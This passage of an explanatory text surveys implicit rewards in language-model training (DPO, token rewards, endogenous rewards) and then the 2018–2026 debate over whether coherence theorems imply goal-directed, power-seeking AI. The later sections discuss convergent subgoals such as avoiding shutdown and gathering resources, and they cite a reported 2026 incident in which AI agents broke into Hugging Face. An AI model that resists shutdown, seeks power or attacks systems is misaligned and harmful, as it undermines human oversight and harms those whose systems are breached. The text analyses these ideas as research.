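predicts the comparisons as well as possible. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the model's implicit reward.

The identity holds for any model, even one with random weights, so it cannot explain why DPO produces good models. The information about which answers are better comes from the comparisons. Suppose 75% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the reference model gives both the same probability, and β = 0.1. The rewards must then differ by log 3, or about 1.10, and the optimal model's odds of A over B are exp((log 3)/0.1) = 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. If 75% had preferred B, the same method would have reversed these odds, and the resulting model would also have been optimal for its implicit reward.

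Rafailov and colleagues tested the method on models with up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, their model's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained by a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. This is evidence that the training works, but it does not show whether the implicit reward can judge answers that it was not fitted to. They left to later work the comparison with explicit reward models on new kinds of text.

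### One model and three references

Suppose β = 0.1 and a model answers a prompt with A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, while the reference model gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The rewards are then 0.1 × log(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.059 for A and 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) ≈ −0.161 for B.

Comparing the original 90/10 model with three other policies illustrates that it is optimal for these rewards. It has an average reward of 0.037 and a penalty of 0.037, for a total of 0. Always answering A raises the average reward to 0.059 but raises the penalty to 0.069, for a total of −0.011. Tossing a coin has no penalty, but its average reward is −0.051, which is also its total. Always answering B has the lowest total, −0.230.

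The rewards change if the observer picks another reference. The last column of the table gives the percentage of people who would prefer A, according to the Bradley–Terry model.

| Reference probabilities (A, B) | Reward for A | Reward for B | Implied preference for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.059 | −0.161 | 55% |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.99, 0.01 | −0.010 | 0.230 | 44% |

Every row uses the same model. The second reference is the model itself, so the reward is zero. With the third reference, B has a higher reward than A even though the model produces A nine times as often.

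For a model trained with DPO, the training history determines which reference to use, and the implicit reward then measures what training changed. In the last row, training raised the probability of B from 1% to 10%, which suggests that the comparisons favoured B. The implicit reward therefore gives information about the training data, but to predict what the model will do, an observer also needs the reference and β, just as they need λ in the entropy-regularised objective.

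Many applications make a model deterministic by always choosing its most probable continuation. No finite reward makes such a policy optimal under this objective, and the same is true with an entropy bonus.

### Rewards for single tokens

DPO treats a whole answer as one action, although a language model produces it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derive a version for single tokens. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends it. Rewards are not discounted. Because the state contains the whole history, as in a game tree, any way of writing text is optimal for some reward, even if the reward can depend only on the state.

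A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token and turns the logits into probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues treat the logits as the values Q(s,a) of an optimal agent. The value of a state is then V(s) = β log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/β), where the sum runs over all tokens a. If s′ is the text after adding token a, the reward is

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s′) − β log π_ref(a|s),

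with V(s′) set to zero when the answer ends. Any logits at all give some reward in this way, so every language model is optimal for a reward on tokens. They add that this reward may not be "smooth or well-behaved".

Adding the same number to every logit in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the rewards for single tokens can depend on numbers that have no effect on the output. For example, with β = 1 and no reference term, consider a model that begins its answer with "yes" with probability 0.8. If all its logits are logarithms of probabilities, every V is zero and the reward for "yes" is log 0.8 = −0.22. If 5 is then added to every logit for the token after "yes", the model behaves as before, but V after "yes" becomes 5. The reward for "yes" drops to −5.22 and the reward for the next token rises by 5, so the total for the answer is the same. This is an instance of potential shaping.

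Using β log(π/π_ref) as the reward for each token avoids this problem, because it depends only on probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues tried it on a 2.8-billion-parameter model they had trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and been offered 38,000. The researchers altered a correct summary to say that the offer was 250,000 and that the entry-level job was a management position. The token rewards changed mainly at these two errors, although the training data contained only comparisons of whole summaries.

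That result concerns the reward's usefulness, since the identity does not imply that the reward will be low at the wrong words. But the researchers based it on a few examples they inspected by eye, and they call for larger studies.

A second experiment searched for answers with a high total reward, which here means answers the trained model considers highly probable. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with the preferred human ones on 256 prompts. Keeping the five best partial answers at each step, instead of one, raised the model's win rate by 10 to 15%. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and worse. The implicit reward was therefore useful for limited search, but searching harder exploited its errors.

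The sign of an implicit reward is weak evidence of an answer's quality. Averaged over the reference model's answers, the implicit reward is −β × KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever training has changed the policy. In the example with an even reference, the average is −0.051. Developers often train the reference model on the answers that people preferred, and the implicit rewards of those answers then tend to fall during DPO. The implicit reward still ranks a preferred answer above a rejected one as long as the rejected answer's reward falls further.

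### A reward from any model's probabilities

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, drop both the comparisons and the reference. They read a reward off the logits of any model trained to predict the next token, and call it the endogenous reward. Over a complete answer, it adds up to

α log π(answer|prompt) + V(prompt),

where α plays the part of β. For two answers to the same prompt, the one with the higher reward is simply the more probable one. In the 90/10 example with α = 0.1, the gap between A and B is 0.22, the same as with an even reference.

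They justify this by showing that the logits solve inverse soft Q-learning, an existing inverse reinforcement learning problem. The proof rewrites its objective as the likelihood of the training text, which next-token training already maximises. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had used a similar connection in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They recast inverse soft Q-learning as ordinary likelihood training with an extra term that links the values of successive steps, and used it to fine-tune language models. Such a term can favour one set of logits over another that gives the same probabilities, which likelihood alone cannot do.

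Li and colleagues acknowledge that even full knowledge of how the people who wrote the training text write would not determine those people's true reward, so they make a claim only about comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Suppose the writers are optimal for some true reward plus an entropy bonus with weight α, and the model's log-probabilities for single tokens are never off by more than ε. For answers of H tokens, the preference probabilities under the true reward and the model's implicit reward then differ by at most αHε/2. With α = 1, 100 tokens and ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.5, enough for a 75% preference for one answer to become a 75% preference for the other.

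The size of the error matters less than the assumption that people write good answers more often than bad ones, in exact proportion to the exponential of each answer's worth. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this in the introduction to their paper on DPO. A model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people share without asserting it half the time, and a coding assistant should recognise common programming mistakes without reproducing them. The probability of an answer also falls with every token, whatever its merits. If each token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 20 tokens has a log-probability of −2.1 and one of 100 tokens has −10.5.

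The endogenous reward did better in tests than these doubts might suggest. Using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, Li and colleagues measured how often the reward was higher for the better of two answers in RM-Bench, a standard test of reward models.

| Reward | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
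| best trained reward model overall | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| best prompted judge overall | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |

This tests usefulness and shows that a model's probabilities contain a good deal of information about which answers people consider better. The 0.1-point lead over the best trained reward model is too small to mean much, and it comes entirely from chat. Li and colleagues describe their results as initial.

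In another test they put one of four instructions before the prompt, each describing the preferences of a different field. Every version did best on comparisons from its own field. The version for literature and art, for example, was right on 63% of comparisons from that field and 32 to 36% in the other three. They present this as a strength, because a user can change the reward by changing the instruction. It also means that the model has no single endogenous reward, so anyone reading a reward off the model has to choose an instruction as well as a formula.

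They also trained a model on its own endogenous reward. With an entropy bonus of weight α, the optimal policy would be the original model, because the reward was constructed to make that model optimal. Their theorem leaves out the bonus, so the optimal policy always gives the single most probable answer. They prove an upper bound on its shortfall under the true reward that grows in proportion to H, compared with H² for the original model. A smaller upper bound does not prove that the shortfall itself is smaller. Repeating the procedure gains nothing, because the new model is already optimal for the reward that would be extracted from it.

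In practice they included a small penalty for departing from the original model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training raised the model's average score on five mathematics tests from 33.0 to 38.8. If α equals the weight of the penalty, this training squares the original probabilities and rescales them, which would turn the 90/10 model into one that answers A 98.8% of the time. The improvement shows that making likely answers even more likely can help when those answers are mostly right. They compared the trained model only with the original, so the experiment does not show whether a simpler way of favouring likely answers would have helped as much. They also warn that the method could amplify a model's biases.

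The 2025 survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* classes next-token training as imitation and learning a separate reward model as inverse reinforcement learning. By that classification, the endogenous reward counts as imitation, although the RM-Bench results show that it can still be a practical way to compare answers.

### Implicit rewards on unfamiliar text

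An explicit reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a score. Developers can train it on the same comparisons as a DPO model, so the two kinds of reward are easy to compare. In theory, DPO can represent rewards just as generally, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, for any given reward, some model has an implicit reward that matches it up to a term that depends only on the prompt. They do not prove that training finds a reward that also works on new text.

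Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit rewards on three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, using one of three sets of human or machine comparisons each time. They then tested how often each reward ranked the preferred answer higher. On new examples from the training set's source, the explicit reward was more accurate than the implicit one in 52% of the tests, or about half. On five other sets, it was more accurate in over 90% of the tests, and the implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

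The difference affected further training. Lin and colleagues used each reward to label new answers from a 2-billion-parameter model and then trained the model on those labels. After two rounds, the model beat GPT-4's answers 13.9% of the time with the explicit reward and 11.1% with the implicit one, up from 10.1% before the first round. Both versions were optimal for their own implicit rewards throughout, so the experiment measured only how useful each reward was for training.

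Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that an implicit reward model can recognise good answers without being able to generate them. This rules out one explanation for the gap, that an implicit reward model has a harder job because it must do both. The implicit reward depends on the ratio of the model's probability to the reference's, and both can be tiny. Suppose the reference gives the correct answers to a problem a total probability of one in a million, and β = 0.1. To score every correct answer at least 0.2 above every incorrect one, the model need not raise that probability by more than a factor of e², to about 7 in a million, so it can score the answers this way and still almost never generate a correct one.

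They confirmed this by training a model with 1 billion parameters to recognise correct round trips through a network. Finding such a trip is Leike and colleagues' example of a task that is easier to check than to do. On new networks, the implicit reward was right 99.3% of the time and the explicit reward 98.0%, yet the model with the implicit reward did not generate a single correct trip. The implicit reward therefore contained information that the model's typical behaviour does not show, although all of it was in the probabilities of the model and its reference.

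Razin and colleagues attribute the gap instead to the implicit reward's dependence on the exact words of an answer. Suppose answers are one token long and training adjusts only the final layer, which computes the logits. Training the model to prefer "yes" to "no" raises the logit of "yes" and lowers that of "no", but leaves the logits of "sure" and "nope" unchanged. The implicit rewards of "sure" and "nope" then rise or fall together, so the model learns nothing about which of them is better. An explicit reward is computed from the network's internal representation of an answer, so what it learns about "yes" can carry over to "sure" if the two have similar representations.

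With longer answers, the effect can be worse than no learning. In one experiment, four small language models were asked whether they agreed with various statements, and both kinds of reward were trained to favour four handwritten expressions of agreement over four of disagreement. The rewards were then tested on the same wordings and on paraphrases, for statements that were not in the training data.

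| Answers | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| original wording | 100% | 100% |
| paraphrased | 100% | 1.9% |

Both rewards fit the training comparisons perfectly, but the implicit reward ranked nearly all the paraphrases the wrong way round. A reward that had learned nothing would have scored about 50%. An observer who saw the implicit reward only on the original wordings would have inferred that the goal was to agree, and would have been wrong about almost every other way of agreeing.

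Experiments with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters gave a less extreme result. Explicit rewards usually did better when Razin and colleagues paraphrased the test answers or translated them into French or Spanish, but implicit rewards did as well or better when they trained the models on general chat and tested them on mathematics or code. This qualifies the finding of Lin and colleagues, whose test sets mixed changes of wording with changes of subject. The two studies also differ on familiar text, where Razin and colleagues found that explicit rewards did consistently better in general chat.

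### Recovering a reward that the experimenters know

The experiments so far judge a reward by how well it ranks answers. One can also train a language model on a known reward, apply inverse reinforcement learning to its output and compare the recovered reward with the known one. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, did this with models of 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments, then used its score as the reward to train the models to be less toxic.

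To recover the reward, they paired non-toxic outputs of the trained model with toxic outputs of the original model and looked for a reward that scored the non-toxic outputs higher. The reward was a weighted sum of features from the original model's internal representation of the text. As in Ng and Russell's method, the difference in scores counted double when the toxic output scored higher.

In a small demonstration with sentences such as "The neighbour is pleasant", the recovered reward identified 90% of the non-toxic sentences, and about 75% of the sentences it labelled non-toxic were. Its ranking of sentences correlated only moderately with the true reward's ranking (rank correlation 0.40). In the main experiments, the recovered rewards classified comments with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one, slightly above the original classifier's accuracy.

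These figures show that the recovered reward is useful for detecting toxicity, but they are weaker evidence that the model was trained on that reward. The researchers sorted the outputs by toxicity before looking for a reward, so the pairs already indicated which outputs were toxic. Non-toxic and toxic outputs from two copies of the same untrained model might have produced a similar detector. The recovered reward also outperformed the original classifier, whereas a faithful copy would have repeated the classifier's mistakes.

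Joselowitz and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards fit the same behaviour. They also used the recovered rewards to train new models, which did at least as well in toxicity tests as models trained on the original reward. That may be enough for a developer who wants a less toxic model, but an auditor who wants to know what else the original reward encouraged would have to test the recovered reward on text that a reward based on toxicity and the other candidate rewards would score differently.

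## The dispute over what follows about goals, 2018 to 2026

Researchers who worry about advanced AI have sometimes argued from theorems about rational choice that a sufficiently intelligent machine will pursue goals of its own, with disastrous results. Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that the theorems cannot support this conclusion, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Most who have replied since accept the construction but add an assumption that excludes it. They disagree about what to assume and how safe the assumption is.

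### Shah's argument

Researchers call the theorems, and the reasoning that connects them to real agents, coherence arguments. If an agent's choices break certain rules, some other strategy beats the one it follows. The fruit chooser, for example, paid three pennies to get its own banana back. The von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) theorem covers choices between lotteries. If an agent's preferences satisfy a few axioms, one can give each outcome a utility so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

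Suppose an agent values outcome A at 1 and outcome C at 0, and is indifferent between B and a lottery with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. Then B has a utility of 0.7. A 60% chance of B, with C otherwise, is worth 0.42, so the agent must prefer an even chance of A or C, which is worth 0.5. An observer could check this prediction, so the theorem has testable content as long as the same outcomes appear in different lotteries.

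In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah describes how people argued from such theorems to a warning about AI. In this argument, a superintelligent agent would notice any failure of coherence that humans could notice, so humans should model it as maximising expected utility. Many people agree that such maximisers are dangerous. Much of the supposed danger comes from "convergent instrumental subgoals", such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, which help with almost any goal.

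Shah's objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Any behaviour maximises the expectation of some utility function.
2. Not all behaviour is goal-directed.
3. Therefore a system can maximise some utility function without being goal-directed.

Shah leaves "goal-directed" to intuition and supports the second premise with three examples: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action starting with the letter "A", and an agent whose policy assigns a randomly generated action to each history. He sees no way to exploit any of them. They could even be intelligent, if they predicted the world accurately but never used the predictions to choose their actions. He agrees that nobody would build such an agent, but that depends on what people choose to build and does not follow from the theorems.

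The first premise depends on Shah's version of Dewey's construction, which gives 1 for each action that matches the one the policy prescribes. The utility function must therefore apply to histories that include actions, and the policy must prescribe one action after each history.

One of Leike's co-authors on the reward modelling paper pointed out a further condition, since the construction can fail when a run can end. Suppose a policy switches the agent off at the first step, but would have it wait forever if it were still running after that. Following the policy earns a total reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that refuses to switch off and then waits as prescribed earns 0 at the first step and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 afterwards, so the policy is not optimal. Giving no reward after the first wrong action fixes the construction, as does giving −1 for each wrong action and 0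 for each right one. Shah replied that he had assumed runs that never end, for which his version also works.

Shah later described the twitching robot as a random number generator connected to motor controls. He added that if it broke down, it must have been maximising a utility function that assigned 1 to its breaking at that exact moment. But a robot that really twitches at random does not maximise the expectation of such a function, since a random agent is optimal only if all the actions it might take are equally good. The first premise still holds, but for this robot the utility function does not predict which twitch comes next. The randomly generated policy is different because it is deterministic once generated.

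Shah also argues that the usual reasons to fear utility maximisers already assume goals. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, a classic source for convergent subgoals, defines an artificial intelligence as a system with goals and then derives that it will maximise a utility function. Shah rejects the reverse inference, from maximising a utility function to having goals. Another common worry, that a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic, may not hold for a function that assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to others. A slight error in such a function might only mean assigning 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe.

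He makes an exception for systems that contain an explicit utility function and maximise it. He expects most of these to be goal-directed, because a function that a system represents explicitly must be fairly simple.

About a year after the post, Shah agreed with a reviewer that it constrained which arguments are valid. He claimed that the arguments for AI risk depended on intuitions rather than provable theorems, not that they were wrong. He thought people were likely to build goal-directed agents.

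### Whether a utility function is the best model

Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's argument but thinks it misses a connection between utility maximisation and goal-directedness. Modelling a system as a utility maximiser is always possible but not always a good idea. Fernandez argues that when it is the best way to predict the system, the system's behaviour will seem goal-directed.

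"Best" can mean two things here. It can mean that a utility function makes prediction easier. One could predict a chess program's moves by working through its code on paper, but it is usually easier to ask what one would do in its position to win. It can also mean that the shortest program that predicts the behaviour uses a utility function. To predict the twitching robot, a program can print "twitch" over and over. A program that models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible twitch and picks the one with utility 1 would be longer and no more accurate.

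Dewey's function exists, but this test excludes it because the function adds to a description of the agent, and that description could make the predictions by itself. For systems as simple as a twitching robot, however, the choice of programming language could matter more than the difference between the two programs. For more complicated agents, the test may show that a system optimises without showing what it optimises for, because reversing the signs in one of Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs gives another pair that is about equally simple.

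Shah answered that he had proposed a similar definition himself, but that an argument for AI risk based on it would also apply to harmless things. Many people without technical training have no better model of a laptop than that it pursues some goal, yet they need not fear that it will take over the world. This objection applies more to the first meaning of "best", which depends on who is making the prediction, than to the second. Shah saw the two posts as compatible because he wanted people to base their arguments on goal-directedness, and Fernandez had done so.

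A commenter raised a practical difficulty with testing whether a proposed AI is best modelled as a utility maximiser. The test requires working out what the AI would do and comparing that with what various maximisers would do. Anyone who can do this can probably find out whether the AI would deceive people without first deciding whether it has goals.

Fernandez goes further and expects most systems that pass the test to seek computing power and protect themselves. He imagines being given the twitching robot's utility function as an extremely detailed description of the world, with no mention of the robot's twitching pattern. He says someone with that goal would want more computing power to predict which actions would bring about the described world. This argument can work if the description covers only a final state, because the agent can gather computers first and still bring about that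 state later. It fails if the description covers the whole history and the robot did nothing but twitch, because buying a computer would already depart from that history.

Leike's co-author offered another argument from complexity. An agent that chose independently after every history would need a table with an entry for each one. With two possible observations per step, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ observation sequences after 300 steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any agent that people can build must therefore be more regular than an arbitrary policy. Physical limits exclude most policies, but they still allow some aimless ones, such as the randomly twitching robot that Shah pointed to, which needs no table.

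### What the theorems were supposed to show

Around the same time, LessWrong's users reviewed the site's posts from 2018. Shah had been responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written and lectured on coherence and AI risk. One critical reviewer agreed that maximising expected utility is a vacuous condition if any utility function is allowed, but denied that Yudkowsky had claimed otherwise. The reviewer read Yudkowsky as claiming only that a goal-directed agent must maximise expected utility, which makes expected utility maximisation the right mathematical model for such agents.

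The theorems apply under that reading because it assumes the goals from the start. Shah replied that it hardly mattered whether Yudkowsky had made the stronger claim, because readers came away believing it. He later noted that one talk says its AI is programmed to have "objects of concern", but in a way that makes the assumption easy to miss.

The reviewer also wanted to keep studying goal-directed agents, arguing that defending humanity against dangerous AI would take sophisticated long-term plans and that producing such plans is goal-directed almost by definition. Shah offered Google Maps as a counterexample, since it plans routes for people to follow but does not seek resources. The reviewer replied that Google Maps works only within the model it was given, while a generally intelligent agent would build its own model of the world and find that resources are useful.

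Shah's example of an intelligent agent that ignores its own predictions shows that an agent can know resources are useful without trying to get any. The reviewer's conclusion also assumes that the agent uses its knowledge to choose actions for their results. That may well be true of any AI worth building, but it doesn't follow from the VNM axioms.

### Pressure towards coherence

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that Shah's construction leaves out what goes on inside the agent. An observer may be able to describe some behaviour as coherent even though the agent's actual preferences and beliefs conflict, and that conflict gives the agent a reason to change. Coherence could therefore make goal-directed behaviour more likely without guaranteeing it.

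If the fruit chooser cares about its pennies, for example, it has a reason to give up one of its three preferences, but that reason does not determine which one. Giving up the preference for a cherry over an apple leaves the order apple, banana, cherry. Giving up one of the others puts either the banana or the cherry first. A chooser whose real goal is to complete the circle has no reason to change.

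Shah replied that Grace had misunderstood which step he rejected. He agreed that the argument works if an agent cares about things and those things are probably simple, but he rejected the earlier inference from an agent being intelligent to it caring about anything. He doubted that one could accurately describe GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as caring about things. He also thought it had not been obvious in advance that expert systems, programs built from rules supplied by specialists, could not lead to general intelligence.

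Grace then distinguished between weakly having goals, which means sometimes being drawn towards some outcomes, and strongly having goals, which means pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. She thought coherence pushes systems from weakly to strongly having goals. Shah agreed that this made sense, but neither of them knew how strong the push was. It might begin as soon as a system has any goals, or it might be weak until the system is already close to maximally goal-directed.

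AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a summary that Grace wrote after the exchange, accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour. It limits the pressure to creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart. Shah said the summary looked good to him. Rob Bensinger suggested that the title of Shah's post had added to the confusion. In ordinary speech "imply" often means "make likely", so he proposed "entail", which Shah's title now uses. Fernandez's title preserves the original wording, "do not imply".

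Richard Ngo, who also commented on Grace's post, thought a more basic problem remained. If an agent's behaviour defines its utility function, then any agent maximises one. Grace avoids this by appealing to preferences inside the agent, but in a footnote she suggests recognising a preference by its tendency to produce actions that favour certain outcomes in a range of circumstances, which is again a fact about behaviour. Ngo said he did not know what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximiser, and thought nobody else did either, but he did not call Grace's claim false.

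Ngo compared utility to the "health points" of video game characters, who die when their points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always good. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but doctors do not yet know how to count a patient's points. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a theorem showing how to use such points to decide which patients to treat first would be a great advance, even if it left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed, but thought the points would be little use for designing an artificial liver, which requires knowing about cells and tissues. He thought using utilities to design an AI was the same mistake, because one would need to know about the AI's concepts, instincts and desires.

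Ngo's objection is strongest when the observer sees behaviour in a single environment. Grace's range of circumstances adds some content, just as observing the same agent in two environments ruled out some rewards on states and actions, but only if the agent must pursue the same outcomes throughout, described in terms that somebody chose beforehand. In the same discussion, Adam Shimi hoped to find such restrictions by studying how agents think, so that maximising a permitted utility function would capture most of what people mean by having a goal. Ngo was sceptical, because early AI researchers had failed to translate concepts into formal terms.

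### Restricting what utility may depend on

Other readers proposed that utility should depend on the state of the world, not on the agent's history. One of them thought Yudkowsky had always meant this, because his examples of circular preferences are no longer circular if utility can depend on the time.

Shah agreed that a utility function on states would be a stronger assumption, but said that this assumption came from intuition, not from the theorem, which applies to any set of outcomes. He also doubted that it would be enough unless the states recorded only features that humans care about, because a more detailed state may contain traces of the whole history. Another commenter stipulated that the state contain no log of the agent's actions. Shah asked why anyone would expect an AI to have such preferences.

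A milder proposal would let utility depend on the history only in proportion to the time spent in each state. An agent that prefers one hour in state A to one hour in state B must then also prefer ten hours in A to ten hours in B. This excludes utilities that reward whatever the agent did, but also many sensible preferences. For example, someone may prefer an hour of swimming to an hour of reading, but ten hours of reading to ten hours of swimming.

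In his theorems about power-seeking, Turner argues that the awkward utility functions are rare instead of excluding them. He accepts that twitching or doing nothing is optimal for some reward functions, but shows that such functions are not typical if the reward of each state is drawn at random. What counts as typical depends on what is drawn at random. In the two-state environment, an agent that takes ten steps from a known start has 1,024 possible sequences of actions. If each state gets a random reward, only two of these can be best, because the best plan is always to go to the better state and stay there. If each complete history gets its own random utility, all 1,024 are equally likely to be best. Turner's approach therefore replaces the ban on history-based utilities with an assumption about which utilities are likely.

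### A theorem about final states

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) explicitly restricts its result to an MDP in which only the final state has value and all earlier rewards are zero. The post calls this restriction "load-bearing", and the two-state environment shows why.

Suppose the agent acts twice and then stops. A deterministic policy that may vary with the step makes four binary choices, one for each state at each step, so there are 16 policies. If state 1 is the better place to finish, the agent must go there at the last step from either state, while its choices at the first step do not matter. Four policies do this, and another four are optimal if state 0 is better. Under the other eight, the agent either always stays in its current state at the last step or always switches to the other one. These policies are optimal from every state only if both final states have the same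 value.

Once rewards before the final state are allowed again, each of the 16 policies can be made uniquely optimal. If the final states are worth between 0 and 1, and the agent gets 2 for each action that a chosen policy prescribes, then taking any other action loses 2 and can gain at most 1. The theorem thus excludes action-matching rewards by definition.

Like other restrictions to states, this one excludes nothing if the final state records the agent's path, and constant values still make every policy optimal. The theorem is useful for what the post calls optimisation "at a distance", where an agent acts now for a later result, and where somebody has decided which features of that result may count. According to the post, the proof fails if the agent is uncertain about its current state, as real agents are.

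### The exchange of 2026

Commenting on Shah's post in 2026, Yudkowsky said that the objection missed how his argument worked. His example was an agent that loses three cents each time it goes around a cycle of fruit preferences. An agent could in theory have an infinitely strong preference for histories that contain such a cycle. But in almost any environment that grades later outcomes, reinforcement learning would penalize the waste and train the preference away. He argued that natural selection has done the same to living things, which mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. He also cited the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In his view, the attack succeeded because the agents had not formed the kind of arbitrary preferences about histories that would have made them too incoherent to carry it out.

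One reply divided the argument for danger into two claims. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, and the second is that such an agent, if highly competent, will seek power. Shah had shown only that the first claim needs its own justification. Yudkowsky had now supplied one, which the respondent called "a totally valid argument" because developers increasingly train models on tasks whose results a program can check. The respondent also strongly expected future powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but complained that Yudkowsky's earlier writings had tended to assume this without saying so.

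Yudkowsky's argument is compatible with the construction but adds a premise about training. That premise is plausible for habits that lower an agent's score, but grading the result does not affect habits that leave the score unchanged. Grading also selects behaviour, not the reason for it. In the two-state environment, training on a reward for state 1 would favour "go to 1", which is also optimal for a reward on action 1. The Hugging Face attack shows that trained agents can overcome obstacles to reach a result, so aimless behaviour is a poor model of them, but it does not show which outcomes they would pursue elsewhere.

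The rest of the exchange was partly about what "coherence arguments" means. Another commenter objected that the term had always covered a wide range of reasoning, including Yudkowsky's new comment, and that critics kept redefining it narrowly to make it easier to attack. The respondent answered that the comment combined a prediction that developers will keep using training that selects agents for steering towards outcomes with a claim that agents which steer effectively will behave like utility maximisers. The respondent said that only the second was what people usually meant by a coherence argument.

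To show that the prediction matters, the respondent imagined a pretend stock market in a classroom. The pupils do not care how much fake money they end up with, and only want the displayed prices to match their favourite funny numbers. Anyone who wanted the money could easily exploit them, so the market would not look coherent. The other commenter replied that such pupils would soon run out of money, leaving the trading to players with coherent strategies. This is true if pupils have to stop trading when their money runs out, but they can carry on indefinitely if the teacher hands out more every morning. The pressure toward coherence comes from a rule that takes resources away from those who waste them, and whether an AI faces such a rule depends on how people train and use it.

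The second part of the argument is also disputed. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, argues that the idea of convergent subgoals is defined so vaguely that it may never have made meaningful predictions about real systems, and criticises its use to explain the Hugging Face attack. This objection would apply even to an agent that cared only about outcomes, because a theory of what such agents have in common must still specify which behaviour would count against it.
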